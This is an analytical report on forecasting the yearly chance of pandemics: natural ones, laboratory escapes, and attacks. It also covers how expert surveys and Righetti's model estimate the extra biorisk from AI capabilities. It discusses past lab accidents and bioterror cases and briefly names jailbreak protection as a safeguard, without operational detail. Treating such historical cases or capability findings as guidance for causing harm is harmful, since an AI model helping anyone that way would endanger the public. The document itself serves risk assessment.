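The technical annex is also inconsistent about the timing of government measures. It lists timing among the strongest influences on the size of an outbreak, but gives it a coefficient of 0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.41 for how easily the disease spreads. Until the team explains this, the model is weak evidence for how much a faster response would help.

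### Is a pandemic like COVID-19 a 2% or a 4% risk?

The same team estimates that the annual chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 is 2% to 3%, and that the chance of one with at least 10 million deaths is 4.2%. These estimates seem incompatible if COVID-19 caused 6.5 million deaths, because every pandemic that kills at least 10 million people also passes that lower threshold. The Center for Global Development, the think tank that published the 2023 version of the study, included both results in its summary, giving a 66% chance of about 10 million deaths within 25 years and a "50/50 chance" of another pandemic on the scale of COVID-19.

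The two numbers are consistent because they come from different catalogues. Madhav and colleagues take the 4.2% from a catalogue of all the deaths that a disease directly causes. For comparisons with history, including the 2% to 3% for COVID-19, they use a catalogue of the deaths that authorities would report, because historical figures are mostly reported deaths. A simulated pandemic with 10 million actual deaths often has far fewer than 6.5 million reported ones.

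The team estimates that COVID-19 directly killed 11 to 12 million people in 2020 and 2021, about twice the number reported. In the catalogue of all deaths, the chance of a toll that high is about 4% a year. Jamison and colleagues instead use an estimate of 26 million excess deaths up to May 2023 and match COVID-19 to the 25 million row in the table above, which brings the chance back to 2% to 3%. Their figure covers a longer period, but it also includes indirect deaths, such as those caused by overloaded hospitals.

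Based on the catalogue of all deaths, a pandemic like COVID-19 has an annual probability of about 2.5% to 4%, depending on how many people COVID-19 killed. The catalogue of reported deaths gives a lower range because it assumes worse reporting than COVID-19 had. The model gives a 2% to 3% chance for both 6.5 million reported deaths and 20 to 35 million actual deaths, which implies that authorities miss at least two-thirds of the deaths in such a pandemic. They missed about half of COVID-19 deaths in 2020 and 2021.

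The "coin flip" estimate for 25 years is also slightly high. An annual chance of 2% to 3% gives a 40% to 53% chance of at least one pandemic over that period, so 50% is near the top of the range.

### Expected deaths per year

Averaged over all the simulated years, respiratory pandemics kill 2.5 million people a year, 1.6 million of them through influenza and 0.9 million through coronaviruses. This is about as many as HIV, tuberculosis and malaria now kill together, according to Jamison and colleagues. But hardly any single year looks like the average:

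| Deaths in the year | Share of simulated years | Share of all deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 600 | 82% | less than 0.01% |
| 600 to 8 million | 13% | 3% |
| 8 to 50 million | 3.1% | 29% |
| 50 to 100 million | 0.8% | 23% |
| 100 to 200 million | 0.48% | 27% |
| More than 200 million | 0.14% | 18% |

Madhav and colleagues present the middle column as shares of events, but the numbers are consistent only as shares of years. Years with 8 to 50 million deaths average 23 million, so they contribute 0.031 × 23 million, or about 0.7 million, to the yearly average. The same calculation for every row gives a total of 2.5 million. If the column gave shares of events and there were several events per year, the total would be several times as high.

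About two-thirds of the expected deaths come from the 1.4% of years with more than 50 million deaths. Of the five pandemics since 1918, only the 1918 influenza was that severe, so the average depends mainly on events for which there is almost no evidence. The team points out that in such a disaster, governments might respond far more forcefully than in the model, or societies might collapse. Removing only the years with more than 200 million deaths would lower the average to about 2 million.

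The five pandemics since 1918 killed between 97 and 446 million people, adjusted to the 2020 population, or 0.9 to 4.1 million a year over 108 years. As a rough check, the simulated average of 2.5 million deaths a year falls in the middle of this range. But the historical average depends heavily on the starting year. Although starting in 1919 made little difference to the number of pandemics, it lowers the average number of deaths at least ninefold, to about 0.1 million a year, because the 1918 pandemic accounts for nearly all of them.

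The average is therefore a reasonable guide for long-term budgets, if planners treat it as uncertain by a factor of several. It is a poor forecast for next year, when the most likely number of pandemic deaths is close to zero.

The team calls its estimate a lower bound because of the diseases and human-caused epidemics it leaves out. Those omissions do lower the estimate, but the model could still overstate the risk from the diseases it includes.

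### Comparing the estimates

A commercial forecast is similar to the simulation results. In 2023 the health analytics company Airfinity estimated a 27.5% chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 within ten years, or 3.2% a year. *Disease forecasters are convinced there’s a 27% chance of another COVID-like pandemic* (Pringle, 2023) rounds the ten-year figure to 27%. If effective vaccines were available within 100 days of the discovery of a new pathogen, the ten-year chance would fall to 8.1%, or 0.8% a year, according to Airfinity's *A strong pandemic defence system could reduce the chance of another COVID*.

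Faster vaccines would keep some pandemics from becoming as deadly as COVID-19, though they would not stop new viruses from infecting people. An estimate of the chance of a pandemic that kills at least a given number of people is thus partly a forecast of how well the world will respond, and that chance can fall even if new viruses emerge more often.

| Method | Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
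| Count since 1918 | Any of the five pandemics | 4.6% (interval 2–10%) |
| Count since 1918 | At least as deadly as COVID-19 | 1.9% (interval 0.5–6.5%) |
| Marani and colleagues, corrected | At least COVID-19's intensity | 0.8% |
| Marani and colleagues, corrected | At least the intensity of 1918 | 0.1% |
| Madhav and colleagues | At least COVID-19's reported deaths | 2–3% |
| Madhav and colleagues | At least 10 million actual deaths | 4.2% |
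| Airfinity | At least as deadly as COVID-19 | 3.2% |

Estimates of the annual chance of a pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19 range from 0.8% to about 4%. A good starting point is 2% to 3%, close to the simple count and to both models that focus on modern conditions. The 0.8% estimate deserves less weight because of how its method treats the decline of older diseases, though its data and code are public, unlike those of the simulations. For a pandemic of any severity, the simple count of 4.6% is hard to improve on.

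These methods are not fully independent. All of them rely on the same few influenza pandemics, and researchers who built a model after 2020 knew that COVID-19 had just happened. Agreement among the methods is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent measurements would be.

The simulations cover only natural pandemics, while a count of past pandemics includes those of any origin. A forecaster who adds an estimate of human-caused risk to the historical count could therefore count some of that risk twice.

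The estimates have barely changed in recent years. The final 2025 version of the study by Madhav and colleagues keeps the main results of the 2023 version and adds the estimate for 25 million deaths. The years since COVID-19 also give little reason to change the estimates, because at a rate of 4.6% a year, there was a 79% chance that 2021 to 2025 would pass without a new pandemic.

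## How often do accidents and attacks cause epidemics?

The pandemics of the last century are a poor guide to how often accidents or attacks will cause one. Natural pandemics depend mostly on contact between animals and people, which changes over decades. Accidents depend on how many laboratories handle dangerous pathogens and how carefully their staff work. Attacks depend on how many people have both the desire and the skill to start an epidemic. A government can build a dozen laboratories in a few years, and a new technology can change who has the skill, without any change in how often animal viruses infect people.

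Forecasters therefore need other reference classes. For accidents, they can use records of laboratory infections, which are much more common than epidemics, but for attacks they have only a short list of crimes and military programmes.

### Counting laboratory infections

A 1976 survey by Pike listed 4,079 laboratory infections and at least 173 deaths, according to *Improved Biosafety and Biosecurity Measures and/or Strategies to Tackle Laboratory-Acquired Infections*. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) found 309 infections, eight deaths and 16 escapes in journals and online reports. Half of those infections came from one type of *Salmonella*, including an outbreak of 109 cases among students and laboratory staff across the United States. These *Salmonella* infections can be serious, but they have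 no realistic prospect of causing a pandemic.

The largest escape began at a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, in 2019 and caused 10,528 cases of brucellosis, a bacterial disease that rarely passes between people. SARS, which is more relevant to pandemics, escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004. The escapes in Singapore and Taiwan led to one case each, while the one in Beijing led to 11, and the mother of an infected researcher died.

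These totals depend heavily on how hard researchers look. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025) reports 712 infections between 2000 and 2024, more than twice as many as the earlier review, although it covers only about three more years. Most of the difference probably comes from a wider search.

Canadian laboratories must report incidents to the government, and these reports show how much the published record misses. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine infections in six years. Blacksell and colleagues found only three in Canada over more than 20 years, so they missed at least six of the nine. Few accidents lead to infection. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) counts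 361 confirmed exposures from 2016 to 2022, or about 52 a year, compared with one or two infections a year. Few countries require such reports, according to Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*.

*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists 71 accidents and attacks involving the most dangerous pathogens. An earlier review of the medical literature had found only three of them. Most of the 71 happened in the United States, which does a lot of research on these pathogens and lets outsiders request official records. Manheim and Lewis therefore treat their list as a lower bound.

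A longer list would still not give a rate, because a rate needs a denominator, such as laboratory-years (the number of laboratories multiplied by the years they operated). One of the few sources with both a count and a denominator is a set of American reports from 2004 to 2010. It contains 639 reports of releases and 11 infections, none of which spread to anyone else, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013). An average of 292 laboratories were registered to work with the pathogens covered by the reports over those seven years, which makes 2,044 laboratory-years.

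### Two pandemics of uncertain origin

Manheim and Lewis consider it nearly certain that people introduced the influenza virus that spread around the world in 1977. Its genes were almost identical to those of strains from about 1950, as *The Growing Phenomenon of 'Frozen' Virus Genome Sequences* explains. Influenza viruses change constantly as they spread, so this one had probably been frozen for most of the intervening years.

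How the virus got out is less clear. It may have escaped in a laboratory accident or from a trial of a live vaccine, and Manheim and Lewis do not rule out a deliberate release. In April 1976 a WHO expert meeting had urged extreme caution with live vaccines made from a related virus, because the vaccine virus might spread (*Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*). Recent reviews disagree. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* attributes the pandemic to an accidental release during laboratory work, while *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* calls the theories unconfirmed.

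The 1977 pandemic counts as a human-caused epidemic under any of these explanations. But if it began with a vaccine trial, it isn't evidence of how often viruses escape from modern high-security laboratories.

One human-caused pandemic in the 50 years from 1976 to 2025 gives a rate of 2% a year, with a 95% interval from 0.05% to 11%. Counting from 1950 would lower the rate to 1.3%.

COVID-19 is harder to count because researchers still disagree about whether it began with an infected animal or a laboratory accident. A forecaster can count such an outbreak as a fraction of an event. The organisers of a 2022 forecasting tournament planned to ask a panel of experts how likely it was that each outbreak of uncertain origin had escaped from a laboratory, so an outbreak given a 30% chance would count as 0.3 events.

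The unresolved question of whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory makes only a modest difference to the estimated rate of human-caused pandemics of any severity. A forecaster who gives a laboratory origin a 10% chance gets a rate of 2.2% a year (1.1/50), and one who gives it 90% gets 3.8% (1.9/50). For pandemics at least as deadly as COVID-19, the human-caused count depends entirely on this probability, because the 1977 pandemic was too mild to include. The two forecasters would then get 0.2% and 1.8%, a ninefold difference. They should also subtract from the natural count whatever fraction they add to the human-caused one.

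### The dispute over laboratory escapes

Because human-caused pandemics are so few, some researchers calculate the risk from smaller events:

pandemics per laboratory-year = infections per laboratory-year × chance that an infection spreads widely

*Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) applied this to research on influenza viruses that might start a pandemic, shortly after the US government paused funding for some of it. Four of the 11 American infections happened in laboratories at the second-highest safety level. Dividing four by 2,044 laboratory-years gives a 0.2% chance of an infection per laboratory per year. This is probably too low, because the 2,044 also includes laboratories at other safety levels. In simulations and simple models, an infected worker has a 5% to 60% chance of starting a global epidemic. Multiplying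 the two gives about a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a global epidemic per laboratory per year.

Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam whose own research was at issue, used the same American reports but reached an estimate millions of times smaller. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), he argued that the earlier calculation ignored the safety measures in laboratories like his. None of the reported infections involved a virus, so he assumed fewer than one viral infection per 70,000 worker-years. He divided this rate by ten for his laboratory's equipment and training, about three for vaccination and five for antiviral drugs. For ten workers, the result is less than one infection in a million years.

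Fouchier then divided the chance of spread by 100 because vaccinated and treated workers would give off less virus, by another 100 because his laboratory would quarantine them, and by two because he expected the viruses to spread less well between people. He concluded that an infection would spread beyond the laboratory "far less frequently than once every 33 billion years".

Lynn Klotz, a biochemist at an arms control organisation, made a guess in between. *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time for Escape* (Klotz, 2015) assumes that rigorous safety practices cut the infection rate tenfold, and uses a 10% chance of spread as an illustration.

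| Estimate | Infection, per laboratory-year | Chance that it spreads | Both, per laboratory-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | 1 in 500 | 5% to 60% | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 800 |
| Klotz, middle case | 1 in 5,000 | 10% | 1 in 50,000 |
| Fouchier | 1 in 1 million | 0.00025% to 0.003% | 1 in 400 billion to 1 in 33 billion |

The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of about 40 million. The chance of spread accounts for a factor of 20,000 and the infection rate for a factor of 2,000.

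Lipsitch and Inglesby, in their *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015), disputed nearly every step of Fouchier's calculation. They called the tenfold reduction for equipment and training arbitrary. Many of the workers used to calculate the original infection rate already had vaccines and prompt treatment, they pointed out, so Fouchier had counted those benefits twice. They also thought that vaccination and drugs would make a patient five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times.

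Their most important objection is that quarantine and treatment work only if somebody notices the exposure. In three incidents that had recently embarrassed the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), staff wrongly believed that dangerous material was safe and moved it out of a secure laboratory, so the people who received it had no reason to take precautions.

Merler and colleagues estimated from a simulation that an escape has a 5% to 15% chance of going undetected. Suppose that 5% of infections go unnoticed and that treatment and quarantine do nothing in those cases. Even if these measures worked perfectly in the other 95%, they would reduce the chance of spread only 20-fold. Fouchier's two factors of 100 assume a 10,000-fold reduction. He multiplied the benefits of several precautions as if they were independent, but one unnoticed exposure can defeat most of them at once.

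Fouchier is right that the best laboratories are safer than the average one, and Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that a full assessment should allow for this. The disagreement is over how large the allowance should be. In *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time"* (2015), Fouchier complained that Klotz gave no scientific justification for any particular adjustment. This criticism is correct, but it applies equally to several of Fouchier's own factors.

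### From one laboratory to all of them

A small risk per laboratory adds up across many laboratories and years. The chance of at least one escape is again 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is now the yearly chance of an escape from one laboratory and n is the number of laboratory-years. For 30 laboratories over ten years, Klotz calculated a 45% chance of at least one escaped infection at the rate from the American data, 5.8% at a tenth of that rate, and 0.03% at Fouchier's rate.

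The result depends heavily on p. *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) used 0.2% per laboratory-year and estimated an 18% chance of an escape from ten laboratories in ten years. Its worst case used 2.4% and a 30% chance of spread, which gave a 27% chance of a pandemic. The 2.4% comes from a government assessment of a planned laboratory for livestock diseases, which estimated a 70% chance of a release that infects animals over 50 years. That is a weak basis for estimating how often workers catch influenza. The government later lowered the 70% estimate to 0.11%, which a committee of the National Research Council criticised as overly optimistic.

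The most thorough estimate comes from a report of more than 1,000 pages that the consultancy Gryphon Scientific completed for the US government in 2016. According to Undark's *The Challenges of Calculating a Lab Leak Risk*, the report estimated that American influenza and coronavirus laboratories would have one accidental infection every three to 8.5 years, and that about one infection in 250 would lead to a pandemic. Together, these figures imply a 0.05% to 0.13% chance each year of a pandemic starting from an accidental infection in these laboratories. The 0.4% chance that an infection leads to a pandemic is at least 12 times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed and more than 100 times higher than Fouchier's estimate.

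In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) extended Gryphon's work to the whole world. They started from a range of 0.002% to 0.1% a year for American accidents, doubled it to include deliberate misuse, and multiplied it by four because they assumed that a quarter of the research takes place in the United States. This gave 0.016% to 0.8% a year. Multiplying by four also assumes that laboratories elsewhere are as safe as American ones, which nobody has the data to check.

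A reasonable reading of this evidence is that the worldwide accident risk is a few tenths of a percent a year, which would make laboratory pandemics at least ten times rarer than natural ones. This estimate also falls within the very wide interval from the count that includes 1977. But Rocco Casagrande, who co-wrote the Gryphon report, told Undark that the report discusses absolute risk only briefly and explains there "why it's a bad idea". He has more confidence in its comparisons between types of research.

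### The record of attacks

No attack is known to have caused a large epidemic in the past 50 years. Manheim and Lewis describe the main cases since the treaty that bans biological weapons came into force in 1975:

| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| Rhodesia, late 1970s (alleged use by the government) | Thousands of anthrax infections and at least 82 deaths, though the cause is disputed |
| Rajneeshee group, United States, 1984 | 751 cases of food poisoning, no deaths |
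| Aum Shinrikyo, Japan, 1990s | Attempts with anthrax and botulinum toxin failed |
| Anthrax letters, United States, 2001 | 22 infections, five deaths |

Anthrax and botulinum toxin do not spread from person to person in the way that influenza does, and the Rajneeshee group wanted to make people ill for a short time. Most of these cases were therefore closer to poisonings than to failed attempts to start a pandemic. Because they belong to a different reference class, a forecaster who divides zero pandemics by the number of such attacks learns little about what would happen if somebody used a contagious virus.

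The cases show that money and intent were not enough to kill people with a pathogen. The religious sect Aum Shinrikyo failed even though it had far more resources than most terrorist groups and the authorities made almost no effort to stop its biological work. In the 2001 case, investigators concluded that the attacker was a scientist in the US government's biodefence programme. So in every known case where terrorists killed people with a pathogen, the expertise came from a state programme.

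The record is certainly incomplete. Investigators learned of Aum Shinrikyo's biological attempts only because the sect later carried out a successful chemical attack. Governments have even stronger reasons to hide their programmes, since any use of biological weapons would violate international law.

### What zero events in 50 years can show

If epidemics from attacks happen at a constant rate, the chance of none in n years is exp(−rate × n). The upper 95% bound is the rate at which so long a quiet period would have only a 5% chance:

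exp(−rate × n) = 0.05, so rate = 3.0/n

For 50 years the bound is 3/50, or 6% a year. A higher rate would almost certainly have produced at least one event.

The 6% bound is an upper limit, and using it as an estimate would mean expecting three epidemics from attacks every 50 years, right after a 50-year period with none. An estimate of zero is no better, because something that has never happened may still be possible. The chance of 50 years without such an epidemic is 95% if the true rate is 0.1% a year and 61% if it is 1%, so the record only slightly favours the lower rate. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates a rate of 0.15% a year for epidemics caused by lone attackers without advanced AI help. Ruling out a higher rate from the historical record alone would take 2,000 years without such an epidemic.

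The same rule applies to the dispute over laboratories. None of the 11 American infections led to onward spread, which puts the upper bound on the chance of spread at 3/11, or about 27%. None of them involved a virus, so they are even weaker evidence about influenza.

Both the estimate of zero and the 6% upper bound become more misleading if capabilities change. Suppose the rate of successful attacks has doubled every ten years. In the first of the five decades, it would have been a sixteenth of the latest rate, so the early years without an attack are weak evidence about the present. The 50 years would provide as much evidence as about 19 years at the latest rate, and the upper bound on that rate would rise from 6% to about 15%. If the doubling continued, the bound for the next decade would be about 31%. Better vaccines and faster detection would lower the rate. A count of zero is consistent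 with either change, so the forecaster has to estimate the change from other evidence.

### Asking experts instead

Forecasters often turn to expert judgement when the record is this thin. In a 2005 survey for the American senator Richard Lugar, experts put the chance of an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five years at 50%, according to Righetti. That is equivalent to about 13% a year.

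People sometimes cite this figure in discussions of bioterrorism, but a chemical or radiological attack would also have fulfilled the forecast. The list by Manheim and Lewis, which ends in 2016, contains no terrorist attack with a dangerous pathogen after the anthrax letters of 2001. That is a reason to doubt that biological attacks were as likely as the figure might suggest, but it doesn't show that the experts were wrong, because they gave even odds on a much broader category.

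The Forecasting Research Institute asked more specific questions in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade one another. Fourteen of the experts specialised in biological risk. Bridget Williams and the institute describe the results for some of the tournament's 14 biological questions, including those on laboratory escapes, attacks by states and attacks by others.

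The teams also disagreed about which events to include in their reference classes. For a natural pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years, they used base rates between 0.1% and 0.5% a year, depending on which centuries and epidemics they included. They disagreed about whether to count suspected escapes and near misses for laboratory escapes, and failed attempts for attacks. Most counted only events that would have met the exact terms of the question, which gave a base rate of zero for nearly every kind of attack. The exception was a state attack that kills at least 1,000 people, because Japan had used biological weapons against China during the Second World War.

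Most teams then adjusted for technology, which they expected to let more people create a dangerous pathogen. But many forecasters doubted that attackers would want one, because a contagious disease is hard to aim and states and terrorists have simpler weapons.

The most extreme outcome in the survey was that pathogens would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. The specialists in biological risk gave this a 1.01% chance, about 84 times the superforecasters' 0.012%. Only seven specialists answered the final survey, and they were probably more worried than their profession as a whole, because the organisers had recruited some of the experts through groups that work on existential risk. The superforecasters had proved their accuracy mainly on questions about the near future, and that accuracy may not carry over to forecasts for 2100.

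On laboratory escapes and biological attacks, however, the two groups gave fairly similar forecasts. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates to the individual routes, or that the experts may have had in mind routes the questions left out, such as an AI system that releases a pathogen itself. The forecasts for particular routes deserve more weight because participants had to defend them to people who disagreed. The organisers did not ask for reasons for the extinction forecasts, and they kept those questions out of the debate for fear of spreading dangerous ideas.

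## How do forecasters estimate the risk that AI adds?

The forecasts from the 2022 tournament cover total biological risk and do not separate out the part that comes from AI. To estimate that part, forecasters give two probabilities for the same kind of epidemic in the same year, one as things stand and one assuming that AI has a particular capability. They can report the change as a difference or a ratio, and the choice greatly affects how people react.

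### "Five times the risk" or "1.2 percentage points more"?

Suppose an expert estimates a 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic in a given year and thinks a new AI capability would raise it to 1.5%. The risk would be five times as high, a difference of 1.2 percentage points. The danger may seem urgent to someone who hears only the ratio but minor to someone who hears only the difference, since the chance of a year without such an epidemic falls only from 99.7% to 98.5%.

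A rise in annual risk from 0.3% to 1.5% is a fivefold increase, or 1.2 percentage points, but neither number is enough alone. A rise from one in a billion to five in a billion is also fivefold, and hardly anybody would need to act on it. The difference in percentage points shows how much risk is added, but not how bad the event would be. If the epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, the added risk amounts to at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year (0.012 × 100,000). Over ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would rise from 3% to 14%.

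These are the main figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's July 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The experts compared the risk of an epidemic with 100,000 deaths, which need not be a pandemic, in two versions of the year 2028. Perrigo (2025) described their estimate slightly inaccurately in TIME's *In the Loop*, telling readers that human-caused pandemics could now be five times more likely than a year earlier.

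An official deciding whether a safeguard is worth its cost needs to know the difference between the rates of epidemics with and without the AI capability, because the benefit depends on how many epidemics the safeguard prevents. But forecasters can often estimate the ratio of the two rates with more confidence. Suppose they are fairly sure that a capability would double the rate of human-caused epidemics, but they don't know whether these epidemics happen once in 100 years or once in 1,000 years without it. The ratio is two in both cases, while the added risk is 1 percentage point a year in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

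Some forecasters estimate AI's share of total risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts attributed roughly two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI, assuming rapid AI progress. If the other risks stay the same, this means AI triples the total. The survey covered all catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity within five years, so its result can't be applied to epidemics.

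### The survey of July 2025

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Participants estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then revised that estimate for thirteen scenarios, each assuming that AI had achieved certain test results by early 2026.

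In one scenario, participants had to assume that AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what has gone wrong in virology experiments. In another, AI gave non-experts several kinds of help with both laboratory work and planning.

| Scenario | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| No assumption about AI | 0.3% | 0.38% |
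| AI matches the best team on the virology test | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| AI gives non-experts several kinds of practical help | 2.3% | 3% |

In the last row, both groups expected roughly an eightfold increase, which fits the institute's description of their results as similar. They differed more on the virology test, where the experts' estimate rose fivefold and the superforecasters' less than twofold. The superforecasters apparently gave less weight to a test score and more to evidence that people could use the help. Their starting estimate was also slightly higher than the experts', whereas Williams found the reverse for most biological risks in the 2022 tournament.

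The participants disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. Righetti, who used the survey's answers in a separate model, reports that estimates of how often non-experts would succeed at laboratory work differed by several orders of magnitude, even without the most extreme answers. On one question about whether a released virus could spread, the answers formed two distant clusters. In such cases the median can fall between the clusters, at a value few participants believe.

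Participants also estimated when AI would reach each capability, and most experts expected this between 2030 and 2040. But the institute, working with the biosecurity research organisation SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the best team on the virology test in April 2025. The institute thinks AI has probably also met a second condition, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

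### Does the 1.5% now apply?

A conditional forecast covers more than the effect of the capability itself, so 1.5% doesn't automatically replace 0.3% as the current forecast, even if AI has met the condition. An expert who expects AI to match virologists in 2032, when asked to suppose that it does so by early 2026, will probably imagine that AI is progressing much faster in general. Part of the increase then comes from other capabilities that the expert expects to arrive early too. If AI passed the test only because the test was easier than it looked, that part of the increase doesn't apply.

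The experts' other answers give some reason to suspect this. Their median forecast was 1.25% for a scenario in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, lower than the 1.5% for the virology test, although practical success ought to be more worrying than good answers to questions. With only 46 experts, a gap this small could be due to chance, but it suggests that the forecasts do not rank the capabilities very precisely.

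The 0.3% is also not a forecast for a world without AI. It is the experts' overall forecast for 2028, so it already includes some chance that AI would reach the capability. If *q* is that chance and *r* is the risk when AI does not reach it, then

0.3% = *q* × 1.5% + (1 − *q*) × *r*

For *q* = 10%, *r* is (0.3% − 0.15%)/0.9, or about 0.17%. The capability would then multiply the risk by nine rather than five, and the difference would be 1.3 percentage points instead of 1.2. At *q* = 20%, *r* falls to zero, and a higher *q* would make it negative, so an expert who gave both forecasts must have thought the capability had at most a 20% chance of arriving in time. The medians may come from different people, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that the ratio is more sensitive than the difference to what the baseline includes.

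A more basic objection is that the experts had little evidence. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research and judged the existing studies to be at an early stage, often speculative, or limited in their methods and transparency. Surveying more experts doesn't fix this, because a survey can't supply observations that none of them has.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the results of the 2022 tournament as the "gold standard" for future risks from biology. It argues that they are probably the best estimates in the world, because many people with good forecasting records made them after hearing from experts, and had incentives to do well. This is a reasonable argument for using the forecasts when a decision can't wait, though even the best available estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten.

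### How much did the experts expect safeguards to help?

The survey also covered safeguards. Participants again assumed that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, which had raised the median expert's forecast to 1.25%. They then added two sets of measures:

- Companies keep the weights of the most advanced models private and protect the models against jailbreaks. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a jailbreak is a request designed to make a model ignore its safety rules.
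- Major economies require companies that make synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders.

With both safeguards in place, the median fell to 0.4%, or 1.3 times the overall forecast, down from about four times. The experts therefore expected the safeguards to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk, cutting it from 0.95 percentage points to 0.1.

The 0.4% forecast assumes that countries and companies actually carry out the safeguards. If even one equally capable model had public weights, the first condition would fail and the forecast would no longer apply.

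### Righetti's model

Survey participants can reach an overall probability in any way they like. For GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI governance, Righetti instead calculated one from separate factors. His outcome is narrower than the survey's because it includes only deliberate attacks by individuals or groups of up to five people who act without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. It is also broader because it counts any resulting epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths.

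The calculation is a multiplication:

expected deaths per year = people able × share who try each year × chance that an attempt causes an epidemic × deaths in the epidemic

Righetti makes this estimate separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science or technology, and everyone else, then adds up the results. He gives each factor a range instead of a single value. A computer draws a random value from each range and multiplies the values together, repeating this 100,000 times to produce a range for the answer.

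In his main AI scenario, trials show that AI raises the share of science graduates who can do the laboratory work by ten percentage points, from about 1% to 11%. AI also helps them make plans that a panel of security experts rates as satisfactory. No additional safeguards are in place. The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals:

| | Baseline | With the AI capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| People able | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.9 million) |
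| Chance that an attempt causes an epidemic | 20% (10–40%) | 20% (10–40%) |
| Annual chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million (0.1–10 million) | 2.5 million (0.1–10 million) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk rises only sevenfold, because Righetti assumes that people with less training are less likely to try. By his central estimates, biologists with doctorates make about three-quarters of the attempts in the baseline and about a fifth with the AI capabilities. The much larger group of science graduates accounts for most of the rest.

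The sevenfold increase is less uncertain than either annual probability, because most of the uncertainty concerns factors that both columns share. If far fewer people want to cause an epidemic than Righetti thinks, both probabilities fall and their ratio hardly changes. The ratio still depends on the factors that he changed between the columns, but the considerable overlap between the two intervals doesn't mean that AI might make no difference.

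The report's summary table gives 67% for biologists with doctorates, which is the share who would succeed, although the row's label describes the share of capable people who "would still be caught or stopped". The detailed table gives 65% for the same group as a success rate, and Righetti explains that he rated them higher because they seem better able to overcome obstacles. If the percentages are success rates, his central estimates give about 124,000 people able to succeed. If they are failure rates, the result is about 306,000, which is much further from the reported 89,000. For the other two groups, the report gives 33% in one table and 26% in others, a difference that would change the baseline risk by only about a tenth.

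### The share of people who try

The least well-supported estimate is how many people would attempt such an attack. Righetti considered several reference classes, including past plots, where he found about two cases in 30 years in which science graduates might have tried to cause an epidemic if they could. He converted this into 0.01 attempts per million graduates a year. Publicly known attempts to assassinate American presidents suggest a rate of about 0.1 per million Americans a year, and he assumed that attempts to cause an epidemic might be roughly as frequent. He settled on 0.03 per million a year, with a range from 0.003 to 0.3.

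Even a count of past plots may be far too low, because the police do not always publicise the plots they stop. The public record contains about 0.3 incidents a year in the United States involving the poison ricin, but some specialists Righetti interviewed believed that more than ten people a year intend to use it. If plots to cause epidemics go unrecorded at the same rate, the estimate should be over 30 times as high, though nobody outside the security services can check this.

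Righetti also assumed that AI would double the share of people without doctorates who try, since a better chance of success might attract more of them. With his central estimates, the annual chance of an epidemic in the AI scenario is about 1.1%, but it would be about 0.7% without the doubling. So nearly half of the added risk comes from an assumption about people's motives, which no test of an AI model can measure.

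Critics of terrorism risk models have long objected to treating an attacker's choices as fixed probabilities. A city's flood defences don't change the chance of a hurricane, but an attacker who learns of a defence can choose another target or weapon. In 2008 a committee of the National Academies criticised the US Department of Homeland Security's model of bioterrorism largely on these grounds. Gerald Brown and Tony Cox argued in 2011 that such models can mislead their users. Righetti cites both works when discussing whether anybody should put numbers on terrorism.

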